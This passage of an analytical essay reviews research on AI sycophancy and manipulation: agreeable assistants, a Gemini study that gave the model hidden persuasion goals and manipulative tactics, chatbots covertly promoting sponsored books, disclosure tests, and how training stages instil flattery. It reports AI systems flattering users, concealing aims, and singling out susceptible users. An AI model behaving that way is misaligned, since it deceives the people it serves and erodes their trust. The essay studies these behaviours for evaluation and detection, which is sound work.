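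The accurate version was less popular, and it brought no clear benefit either. People changed their opinions in about 37% of discussions with either version. Their confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accurate version and 4% with the unmodified one, but it is unclear whether they had been too confident before. In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. People who used the accurate version added about 15 words, compared with 9 for those who used the unmodified one, but their final emails were no better. Given the margin of error, an advantage of more than about 0.2 on the five-point marking scale is unlikely. The emails were simple, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, so there may have been little for frank criticism to improve.

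Naveed and Fain note that their participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers, since the study measured accuracy and approval in different tasks. Their instructions also changed the assistant's manner, not just its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked how the accurate version spoke to them without objecting to hearing the other side.

Many people don't prefer an agreeable assistant when they can compare it with others. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try the agreeable, neutral and challenging assistants without labels and choose one to continue with. The agreeable one was chosen by 54.6%, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. The other 45.4% chose one of the other two, and those who picked the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. A developer that shipped only the most popular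 version would give nearly half of these people an assistant they liked less.

### One test, two winners

How users rate an assistant can depend a lot on when the company asks. Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 users to each of two versions of an assistant. It asks them to rate a conversation right after it ends, then asks a week later whether they still think the conversation was good for them.

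| Measure | Version A | Version B | Version that ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved at once | 700 | 620 | A |
| Endorsed a week later | 450 | 560 | B |
| Average of the two | 575 | 590 | B |

Version A leads by 8 percentage points on immediate approval, and version B leads by 11 on endorsement after a week. The margin of error is about 4 points on each measure, so neither lead is likely to be due to chance. If everyone answered both questions, at least 250 of the people who approved of version A no longer endorsed it after a week, compared with at least 60 for version B. If the company combined the measures, the result would depend on how it weighted them, and version A would win if immediate approval counted for more than about 58% of the total.

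Not all real users answer a follow-up question. Suppose only 600 users of version A and 800 of version B answered, and the 450 and 560 endorsements came from them.

| A week later | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who answered | 600 | 800 |
| Endorsed, as a share of those who answered | 75% | 70% |
| Endorsed, as a share of all 1,000 | 45% | 56% |
| Possible range if everyone had answered | 45% to 85% | 56% to 76% |

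Version A now wins among the people who answered, and version B wins if the company counts silence as a no. If the missing users of both versions would have endorsed them at the same rate, version B is ahead overall as long as that rate is below 55%. The company can't work out the rate from the answers it has. Some people stop replying because they regret using the assistant, and others because it solved their problem and they have moved on. A company that asks its follow-up question inside the app will miss both groups.

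Dropouts hardly affect Batista and Griffiths's result, because the difference in confidence was so large. In the random-sequence group, 16.1% of people never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. Even if everyone missing from the random group had gained 9.5 points, the group's average would still have fallen by about 46 points. Ibrahim and colleagues found a much smaller gap in social satisfaction. About 16% of people with an assistant didn't complete all 12 sessions, with no significant difference between the groups. By a rough calculation, the gap would disappear if those who left the agreeable group were about one point more satisfied than those who left the neutral group. That is possible, but one point is a big difference on a seven-point scale.

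Waiting a week doesn't answer the circularity objection described earlier, but it does at least let users find out whether the advice worked.

### From group averages to one user

These experiments give good reason not to choose which version of an assistant to release by user approval alone, at least for personal advice and political discussion. In those settings, people preferred assistants that made them surer of themselves, but the preference came with no measurable lasting benefit. The writing study provides no similar evidence against relying on approval for help with emails, and none of the experiments tested coding or translation, where users can often check whether the answer works.

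These findings give much less reason to tell a particular user that her liking for an assistant is distorted. Assuming ratings of social satisfaction follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person from the agreeable-assistant group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral-assistant group only about 56% of the time. Most of the difference in satisfaction between any two people has nothing to do with the assistant. The user could belong to the large minority whom the agreeable assistant did not harm, and her fondness for it wouldn't show whether she did.

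The same caution applies when a user has died. In October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with severe epilepsy, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her to reduce her medication before she died. Business Standard points out that the experiments by Cheng and colleagues cannot prove that sycophancy caused her death. Her parents would need evidence from her conversations and medical history.

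### A trial that would settle more

A better trial would separate the effects of a warm tone from those of one-sided facts in conversations about real decisions. Researchers could assign people who are thinking of changing jobs to one of four assistants, each either warm or plain in tone and giving either both sides or only the user's side. A fifth group would use no assistant. The one-sided versions should be no worse than products already on sale, so that nobody gets more dangerous advice by taking part.

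The researchers would ask participants beforehand what they hoped to achieve, and then ask them to rate each conversation afterwards. After three months, they would ask whether participants still endorsed the advice, and check facts that don't depend on opinions of the assistant, such as income, savings and whether participants had found work. If the advice concerned a quarrel, the researchers could ask the other party whether it had been resolved. They would need to pay participants to answer the last survey, including those who had stopped using the assistant, and publish in advance which outcome counts most.

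The trial would be a manageable size. To detect a difference between 50% and 55% of people reaching their goal, about 3,100 people across the four assistant groups would need to finish, which means recruiting roughly 3,700 if the dropout rate matched that of the three-week study. The analysis would pool the two warm groups and compare them with the two plain ones, then regroup the same people to test the effect of the facts.

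The main result would be whether immediate ratings ranked the four assistants in the same order as the outcomes three months later. If the warm assistant that gave both sides came first on both measures, developers could stop presenting one-sided facts without losing much approval. If the warm, one-sided assistant got the best ratings but its users ended up with the least savings, a company that kept choosing versions by thumbs-up would know roughly how much money that was costing people like Ruth.

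## Whether a manipulated change of preference can be detected

To detect manipulation, a tester has to show that the system changed what a person wants, and that it did so by a method that fails the tester's chosen test of legitimacy. A trial showing that an assistant cost people money would not be enough, because those people might have wanted the same things throughout and followed bad advice.

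Whether a user's preference changed and whether the chatbot used a manipulative method are separate questions. A chatbot may try to frighten a user into buying a supplement and fail to change her mind. It may also change her mind by accurately describing the side effects, which few people would object to. Researchers are now much better at measuring changes in preference than at judging whether the method was manipulative.

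### A chatbot against a set of cards

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to measure both in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India, using three tasks in each country. In one, people rated their support for a policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In another, they divided an imaginary sum, such as £1,000, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health task, they rated their preference between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects.

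Participants gave a score from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. About a third of them learned by turning over cards whose arguments favoured one side. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden instruction to promote one side. For about half of these people, the researchers also told Gemini to use specific manipulative tactics. For the others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Participants could then act on their views by giving up part of a bonus payment, for example to pay for a trial of the supplement.

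The percentages below are calculated from the counts Akbulut and colleagues published. "Changed sides" covers only people who began opposed to the promoted side, and "moved further" covers those who began neutral or in favour.

| Task and outcome | Cards | Gemini with a goal only | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: moved further | 47% | 55% | 56% |
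| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: moved further | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: moved further | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had its largest effects in the finance task, which asked people how to divide the money for the most profit. This mainly measured their beliefs about the two funds, since they presumably wanted a profit both before and after. The health task comes closer to measuring a preference, because people had to weigh strength against side effects. Gemini had much smaller effects there. When given only a goal, it was significantly worse than the cards at moving people further and no better at making them change sides. When told to manipulate, it made more people change sides than the cards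 did, but hardly any more of them paid for the supplement.

The comparison may explain part of the weak result on health. Akbulut and colleagues presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group, and these cards changed more minds than the cards in the other tasks. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other subjects. The result therefore shows only that Gemini often influenced health preferences no more than some persuasive reviews did, not that its influence was small.

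In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India changed their views and acted on them at different rates from people in the UK and the United States. This is a good reason not to assume that a result from one country holds in another. But the analysis pooled the experimental groups within each country, apparently including the people who saw cards, so the difference may be in how people respond to one-sided information from any source.

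### Whether more manipulative tactics meant larger changes

To measure how often Gemini used manipulative tactics, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model check its replies in the policy task for eight of them: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning another group, sowing doubt about other sources, sowing doubt about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they gave Gemini only a goal.

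In this task, Gemini used the tactics more than three times as often, but 49% of people changed sides compared with 46%, a difference that could easily be chance. Explicit instructions to manipulate did produce larger changes on some finance and health measures, but the researchers didn't count tactics in those conversations, so it is unknown whether the tactics were responsible.

People changed less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Gemini may also have appealed to fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are.

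The counts are also rough. The language model was correct on about 95% of examples with clear answers, but matched people's labels on only 57% of a harder set. Experts reviewed a small sample of the harder set, and their agreement with the model was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement with ordinary readers was slightly below zero, or slightly worse than chance.

The list doesn't include flattery or unwarranted agreement. If the assistant had spent a month endorsing everything Ruth said about her job, it might have scored close to zero for manipulation. It would have scored higher if it had warned her not to trust her brother.

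### What counts as a changed preference

The percentages for changing sides depend on a threshold at 50. In the health task, stopping at exactly 50 counts as a change. Someone who moves from 48 to 52 towards the promoted supplement therefore counts as having changed her preference, while someone who moves from 10 to 49 doesn't, although she went from strong opposition to near indifference.

To count as moving further, a person must instead cover at least half the distance between her first score and the end of the scale. Someone who starts at 60 has to reach 80, but someone who starts at 98 needs to move only one point.

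The researchers applied the same thresholds to everyone, so random wobbling around 50 should affect the cards and Gemini about equally. But the thresholds can still hide a difference between the groups. In an invented comparison, people's average score for a supplement rises from 45 to 60 with an AI and from 45 to 52 with static information. The AI's effect, compared with the static information, is:

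(60 − 45) − (52 − 45) = 15 − 7 = 8 points

If everyone had moved exactly as far as their group's average, everyone in both groups would have crossed 50, and a count of people who changed sides would show no effect. The count would also show no effect if everyone had started at 30 and moved just as far, because the AI group would have finished at 45 and the other group at 37, both below 50. Researchers should therefore report the average movement and the spread of starting scores alongside any threshold.

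If people were randomly assigned to the two groups and the difference is too large to be chance, the 8 points are evidence of influence, but not yet of manipulation. The extra movement might have come from the chatbot answering questions, which a card can't do, and so helping people understand the supplements better. It might also have come from the chatbot frightening them, or from both.

#### Influence without any attempt to persuade

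A system can shift people's priorities even when nobody has asked it to promote anything. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The others read a fixed set of considerations that the same models had produced.

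On a standard questionnaire right after the conversations, people gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did. The differences were between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and came mainly from values such as achievement and power. By the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI, the differences had shrunk to nearly zero. People's impressions of the models didn't predict who had shifted.

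This is good evidence that influence doesn't require a persuasive aim, but it isn't evidence of manipulation if manipulation requires one. It also shows that the result can depend on when people are tested. A tester who asked only right after the conversations might have reported a change in people's values, while one who waited until after the next dilemma would have found almost no change. Akbulut and colleagues collected the final score in the same session as the conversation, so their results can't show how many of the changed preferences lasted until the next day.

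### Predicting a change before it happens

Before chatbots became common, researchers worried about the same problem in recommender systems. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed that before releasing a new recommender, a company should predict how it would change users' preferences. They trained a model on records of what users were shown and what they chose. The model inferred each user's preferences at each step, then simulated how those preferences would develop under a different recommender.

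The company would then compare the predicted path with a "safe" one, a way for preferences to develop that it has reason to trust. The distance between them is:

D = Σ E[ x_t · u_t − x_t · s_t ]

Here x_t is the item the person picks at step t under the new recommender, u_t represents her preferences at that step, and s_t represents the preferences she would have had on the safe path. The product x_t · u_t is how much she values the item. E is the expected value, and Σ sums over the steps.

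Suppose a man picks three videos that are worth 6, 8 and 9 to him by his current tastes. By the tastes he would have had on the safe path, they are worth 5, 3 and 1. The differences add up to a distance of 1 + 5 + 8 = 14. An ordinary measure of engagement would score the recommender at 6 + 8 + 9 = 23 and would not show that the recommender had changed what he likes.

Carroll and colleagues also changed what the recommender was trained to maximise:

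E[ x_t · u_t + ν₁ (x_t · u_0) + ν₂ (x_t · n_t) ]

The preferences u_0 are the ones the person started with, and n_t are those she would have developed with random recommendations. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much each of these counts. If a recommender makes her love videos her earlier self would have hated, it scores higher on the first term, but the other two terms penalise the shift.

In simulations, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on users' current preferences and −0.08 on their original ones. With the penalty, it scored 5.28 and 6.21. The penalty therefore reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company would notice it.

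They simulated the users too, and designed the setting so that changing users' tastes would benefit the recommender. Their predictions were also least accurate where accuracy mattered most, for a recommender trained on simulated users without the penalty. Their method estimated its total on the three measures at 7.17, but the true total was 3.36. The method still ranked it below the penalised version, but a company relying on the estimate would have underestimated the problem.

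#### When no preference is untouched

This method depends on the choice of safe path. If the safe path is the preferences people started with, every later change is suspect, and a recommender trained on that alone would learn to keep people's preferences as they are. Random recommendations allow for some natural change, but they also influence people, since a random selection from a catalogue full of crime dramas will be full of crime dramas. Carroll and colleagues present both as crude approximations and combine them to hedge against the faults of each.

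Neither reveals a preference that nothing has shaped. Someone who joins a new video service may have preferences shaped by ten years on another one. Ruth had no view about evening conversations with an assistant before she tried them, so there was no original preference to preserve. A language model has no obvious equivalent of random recommendations, because random text isn't a conversation.

Later work on language models has relied more on random assignment than on prediction, and almost every experiment has used a different baseline. Akbulut and colleagues used one-sided cards, Rahman and colleagues used fixed text written by AI, and the three-week study of agreeable assistants described earlier used a neutral chatbot and a group with no assistant. The choice of baseline can matter as much as the data. In the invented comparison, suppose that people given no information stay at 45 and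 people who talk to the same AI without a hidden goal reach 49.

| Baseline | Final score with the baseline | Effect of the AI with a goal |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 45 | 15 |
| The same AI without a goal | 49 | 11 |
| One-sided static information | 52 | 8 |

All three results are correct, but they measure different things. A tester should compare the AI with the same AI without the hidden goal to measure that goal's effect, and with a leaflet to find out whether the AI is more dangerous than a leaflet.

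One experiment measured influence on people's choices without needing to find a preference that nothing had influenced. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, secretly marked a random fifth of a catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book from it. By chance, about 20% should have chosen a sponsored book, whatever their tastes were and wherever those tastes came from. The share was 22.4% with an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them.

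Readers could then keep their book or swap it for a dollar, and those the chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as everyone else. The chatbot evidently changed which book people wanted without making them value their choice less. A similar test of an assistant like Ruth's would be much harder, because researchers can't randomly assign people good reasons for quitting.

### Evidence that the method was illegitimate

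Definitions of manipulation draw on incentive, intent, covertness and harm, which testers can rarely observe directly. Testers can instead look for hidden aims, false statements and attempts to target people's weaknesses, and check whether the change in preference persists when people know what the system is doing.

A hidden aim is strong evidence of manipulation on any test that requires people to know who is trying to influence them and why, but users seldom notice one. In the book experiment, only 22.3% of people said the persuading chatbot had been biased, and 14.6% did when Salvi and colleagues told it to conceal its intent. They also measured what share of the books each person identified as promoted really were, giving zero to anyone who noticed no bias. The average for the concealed version was 9.5%. Concealment made the chatbot less effective at selling, but 40.7% of people still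 chose a sponsored book, about twice the rate expected by chance.

In their analysis of manipulation, Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring covertness by testing how well people understand the system, since someone who can predict its behaviour is less likely to be under its covert influence. A tester could ask Ruth what the assistant would have told her if she had leaned towards staying. If she thinks it would still have argued for quitting, when it would in fact have supported staying just as warmly, she has misunderstood something important about the advice she received.

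False statements are the easiest evidence to gather, because a tester can check them against outside facts. They support a finding of manipulation most clearly when the person relied on them. But a chatbot can also mislead with true facts by leaving out others, and the version of Gemini instructed not to invent misinformation still changed many people's minds about policy and finance. A tester also can't check some false statements from a transcript alone. If a chatbot says its only aim is to help someone choose well, the tester has to know its instructions to tell whether that is true.

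To look for targeting, a tester can write to the assistant as several invented people who differ in one respect. Suppose she sends 200 questions about leaving a job, each once as a confident person and once as a lonely one. The assistant encourages the lonely person to keep talking in 60% of its replies and the confident person in 20%. That difference would be hard to explain by chance, and Williams and colleagues found a model that had learned to single out susceptible users in this way. The extra encouragement might still be kind, because a good counsellor would also spend longer with a lonely client. The tester would have to read the replies to see whether they helped the lonely person or only kept her talking. Akbulut and colleagues leave highly personalised influence on vulnerable people to future work, so their counts are of little use for detecting targeting.

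### What happens when people know

A more direct test is to tell people the system's purpose and method and see how much of its effect remains. Under this disclosure test, a change of preference is legitimate to the extent that it would have happened even if the person had known both.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran an experiment with 1,500 British adults and a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and not to reveal this goal. One group got no notice. Another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would promote and the order to conceal its goal.

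| What people were told | Average shift towards the policy, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 |
| That it was AI | 13.1 |
| That it was AI, with its aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, probably because 98% to 99% of people in every group realised they were talking to an AI anyway. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but this experiment suggests that this disclosure does little to protect them from persuasion. Disclosing the aim and instructions roughly halved the effect. People who saw them also argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative.

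The notice halved the effect, but this doesn't show that half of the original effect was manipulation and the rest honest argument. The notice told people that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose, which would make them suspicious even of good arguments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they can't tell which disclosure reduced the effect. The half that remained may not be legitimate either, since people can know that someone is trying to frighten them and still be frightened.

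A further comparison group, given static information and a notice about the sponsor's aim, would help. In the invented example, the AI group ended at 60 and the group with static information at 52. Suppose the same notice lowers the AI group's final score to 56. Half of the 8-point difference then seems to have depended on people not knowing the sponsor's aim. But if the notice also lowers the static-information score from 52 to 48, the difference is still 8 points. People would then be wary of anyone with an agenda, and the drop in the AI group's score would not be evidence of anything special about the conversation.

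Disclosure had much less effect on book buyers. Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books "Sponsored". Of the people warned, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning, and the difference was not statistically significant. The notice was less specific than the one about policies, and people may not mind a sponsor's influence when they are choosing a novel.

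The researchers also told participants afterwards which books the experiment had promoted. In the groups with a persuading chatbot, the share who kept their book rather than taking the dollar then fell by about 5 percentage points from about a third, a drop of roughly one in seven. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels from the start. Regret after a disclosure is therefore weak evidence that concealment caused the original choice. Using regret as a test also has the same circularity problem as reflective endorsement.

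### What an outside tester can observe

In all the experiments with a hidden aim, the researchers wrote the aim themselves, so they knew what to look for and what to disclose. A tester examining a product on the market has to discover the aim first, and Salvi and colleagues point out that this is hard without the system's objectives, constraints and logs.

| Evidence | What an outsider can observe | What she needs from the company |
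|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim | A consistent tilt across many conversations | The instructions and training objectives |
| False statements | Factual errors in the replies she collects | Real conversations, to show how common they are |
| Targeting of weaknesses | Different replies to matched invented users | Replies that draw on real users' histories |
| Survival under disclosure | The effect on people she recruits, once she knows the aim | A truthful statement of that aim |

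An outsider can also measure the change in preferences by recruiting people and assigning them at random. She mainly lacks proof of the system's purpose. A company could give her a misleading statement of the system's aim, and people would then discount the wrong thing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that such statements should be binding and open to audit.

With Ruth's assistant, there may be no hidden instruction to find. If it agreed with her because earlier raters liked agreement, the company could publish every instruction it gave the model without revealing the problem. A tester could still write a notice such as "This assistant tends to support whatever plan you bring to it. It would probably have supported the opposite plan too." The tester could check this by presenting the opposite plan in a new conversation, then show the notice to half of a group of people considering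 changing jobs. If those who saw it ended up much less keen to quit than the others, their enthusiasm had depended partly on mistaking the assistant's agreement for advice.

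## Whether the tendency to agree comes from users or from training

If an assistant supports whatever plan a user brings because it learned from people who picked agreeable replies, users' ratings are suspect as a standard, because they would reward the same habit again. If the developer's own methods made the assistant agreeable, the ratings may be better evidence than critics think, and the developer could fix the fault without overruling anyone's preferences.

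A bias towards agreement can enter at four stages: the preference data, the reward model (or an AI judge that scores replies by written criteria), the optimisation for high scores, and any user profile or memory of earlier conversations given to the assistant in use. But before any of these stages, developers train the model on examples of good answers, and recent evidence suggests that much of the bias is already present by the end of that training.

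### What people choose

Earlier writers had suspected that people's choices teach models to flatter. The best-known evidence for this is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained with human feedback. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user asked whether it was sure.

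"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause of the tendency to agree in 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference dataset. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected which reply people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of their choice. But no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful replies.

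This analysis didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong, and a person who prefers a reply that confirms a correct belief isn't rewarding flattery. To make that distinction, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in the Meta paper *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model first label each user claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. The model then rated the reply from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation) and flagged "inappropriate agreement" if the reply failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. The model matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items.

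They applied this scheme to three sets of preference data.

| Dataset | Who chose | Preferred reply was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers picking the more helpful reply | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

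The HH-RLHF result is close to the one Sharma and colleagues got from the same data. If ties count as half, people preferred the more agreeable reply about 55% of the time, or 5 points above chance. The two teams disagree mostly about how much this effect explains.

The margin in favour of agreement was often largest when the user was right. For valid factual claims, it was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But for invalid claims about morals or other people, it was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Suppose Ruth says her manager is persecuting her, and her only evidence is that he corrected one spreadsheet. Arena voters would tend to favour a reply that agreed with her, while Community Alignment annotators would slightly favour one that didn't.

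So whether people reward flattery depends on who they are and what the developer asks them to judge. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote a message also rates the replies, because that person is likely to believe the mistakes in it. These three datasets can't test the conjecture, because they differ in raters, subjects and instructions all at once. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings like those behind the April 2025 update to GPT-4o are a worse standard than the judgments of independent raters.

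### What reward models and AI judges add

A reward model learns how strongly people prefer a reply as well as how often. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of replies to one mistaken message, and each pair has one reply that agrees and one that corrects. In nine pairs, 60% of raters choose the agreeing reply. In the tenth, the agreeing reply is so fawning that 99% choose the correction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing reply scores ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher in each of the nine pairs and ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.60, lower in the tenth. The agreeing replies therefore have a slightly lower average score than the corrections, even though most raters preferred them in nine of the ten pairs.

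Shapira and colleagues prove that if a reward model can fit people's preferences exactly, the sign of this average determines which kind of reply it scores higher on average. Margins like those in the table above are based only on wins, so they aren't enough to predict what a reward model will learn.

Shapira and colleagues tested what reward models have learned in practice. They took questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer, and had several public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The correcting replies had the higher average score on most questions, but the agreeing replies did on roughly 30% to 40%.

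Some exceptions may come from ignorance rather than a liking for flattery. Sharma and colleagues wrote persuasive replies that endorsed 266 misconceptions, and the reward model behind Claude 2 rated them higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction that explained the mistake higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it rated the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who were not allowed to look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the false beliefs and had nothing to gain from flattery, so they presumably couldn't tell which reply was right.

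An AI judge can reward agreement even if no user prefers it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model, without mentioning sycophancy, to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with judges that emphasised or suppressed each of 20 values.

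After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to show these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for those trained to avoid them and 37.9% for one trained with a neutral judge. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. But it was small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it.

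Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher showed in *Nature* in 2026 that training language models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy, according to a summary by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. The developer chooses how warm an assistant should be, although it may choose warmth because users like it. The result also complicates the suggestion that an assistant could keep its warm tone and drop the one-sided facts. Users may be able to enjoy the tone without the one-sided facts, but training for warmth may produce both.

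### How optimisation enlarges a small difference

Shapira and colleagues also work out what happens when a developer optimises an assistant against a reward model. In the simplest case, all agreeing replies to a message get one score and all correcting replies get another, and the result is:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × g)

Here g is how many points higher agreeing replies score, and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the assistant initially agrees 40% of the time when Ruth claims that accountants always find work within a fortnight.

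| Agreement before | Score gap g | Pressure β | Agreement after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +1 | 1 | 64% |
| 40% | +1 | 2 | 83% |
| 40% | −1 | 1 | 20% |
| 1% | +1 | 1 | 3% |

The last row matters most for deciding where agreement comes from. Optimisation enlarges a tendency the model already has, so a biased reward has little effect on a model that almost never agrees with false claims. Earlier training and the reward can both cause the same flattery, and fixing either would reduce it.

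The experiments broadly fit this account. Shapira and colleagues had a reward model pick the best of a set of replies. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Sharma and colleagues got mixed results with the Claude 2 reward model. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies reduced two kinds of sycophancy. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant became more likely to slant its feedback towards the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. In the experiment with AI judges, the gap between emphasising and suppressing a value grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3 points after 1,000.

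Sharma and colleagues also noticed that the model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and concluded that earlier training had probably contributed. Later papers that cited them to blame human preferences for sycophancy often left this out.

### Agreement before any preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* follows up that observation. Companies rarely release intermediate versions of their models, so the researchers used three families of small models whose developers do: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. They tested each family after initial training on text, after training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), after preference training, and in its final form.

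They used three tests. *SycEval* measures how often a model gives up a correct answer. In an opinion test by Perez and colleagues, a user describes her views and then asks a question with two possible answers, so a model that ignored her views would side with her 50% of the time. *ELEPHANT* measures social sycophancy. All figures are percentages, and higher figures mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Initial training | Example answers | Preference training | Final |
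|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SycEval* | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| *SycEval* | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| *SycEval* | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| *ELEPHANT* | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| *ELEPHANT* | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
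| *ELEPHANT* | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Training on example answers alone had already brought every model to at least 92% of its score after preference training. The models learned the jump in social sycophancy from answers that developers had selected as good.

The 92% figure understates the role of preference training in some cases. On the opinion test, Tülu 3 gained 12.7 points from example answers and another 7.2 from preference training, so preferences accounted for more than a third of the increase up to that point. The *ELEPHANT* averages also hide changes in opposite directions. Preference training increased how often OLMo 3 validated people whom a forum had blamed, from 74.0% to 87.6%, and how often it avoided giving them clear guidance, from 65.8% to 83.9%, but it reduced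 how often the model accepted their framing. The averages include only the change in validation.

OLMo 3's tendency to agree on opinions increased most, by 11.7 points, after preference training had finished, when its developers rewarded answers that a program could check. Neither users' tastes nor the example answers directly explain that increase, which is a reason to test a model again after every training stage.

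#### What the training data contained

The researchers also looked for agreement in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes answers matching the user's view from answers that don't, then measured how strongly samples of the training text activated it. Example answers and preference data activated it about equally on average. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference pairs, counting repeats. The four datasets in each family that activated the pattern most strongly also all consisted of example answers.

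This is weaker evidence than the tests, because the amount of text a model is trained on doesn't measure how much it learns from it. Preference training works by contrasting a chosen reply with a rejected one, so a small amount of data can have a large effect. In all three families, the chosen replies activated the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones, so the preference data did push towards agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same in two of their three datasets and, very weakly, in the third.

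A more serious difficulty is that many of the example answers were written by larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training. Tülu 3 might therefore have copied a habit that another company's model had learned from people's choices. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges this possibility and can't rule it out, because the commercial developers don't publish their methods. The results are good evidence that developers can put flattery into a model before asking anyone to compare replies, but they are much less conclusive about whether the flattery originally came from people's choices.

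### Memory and user profiles

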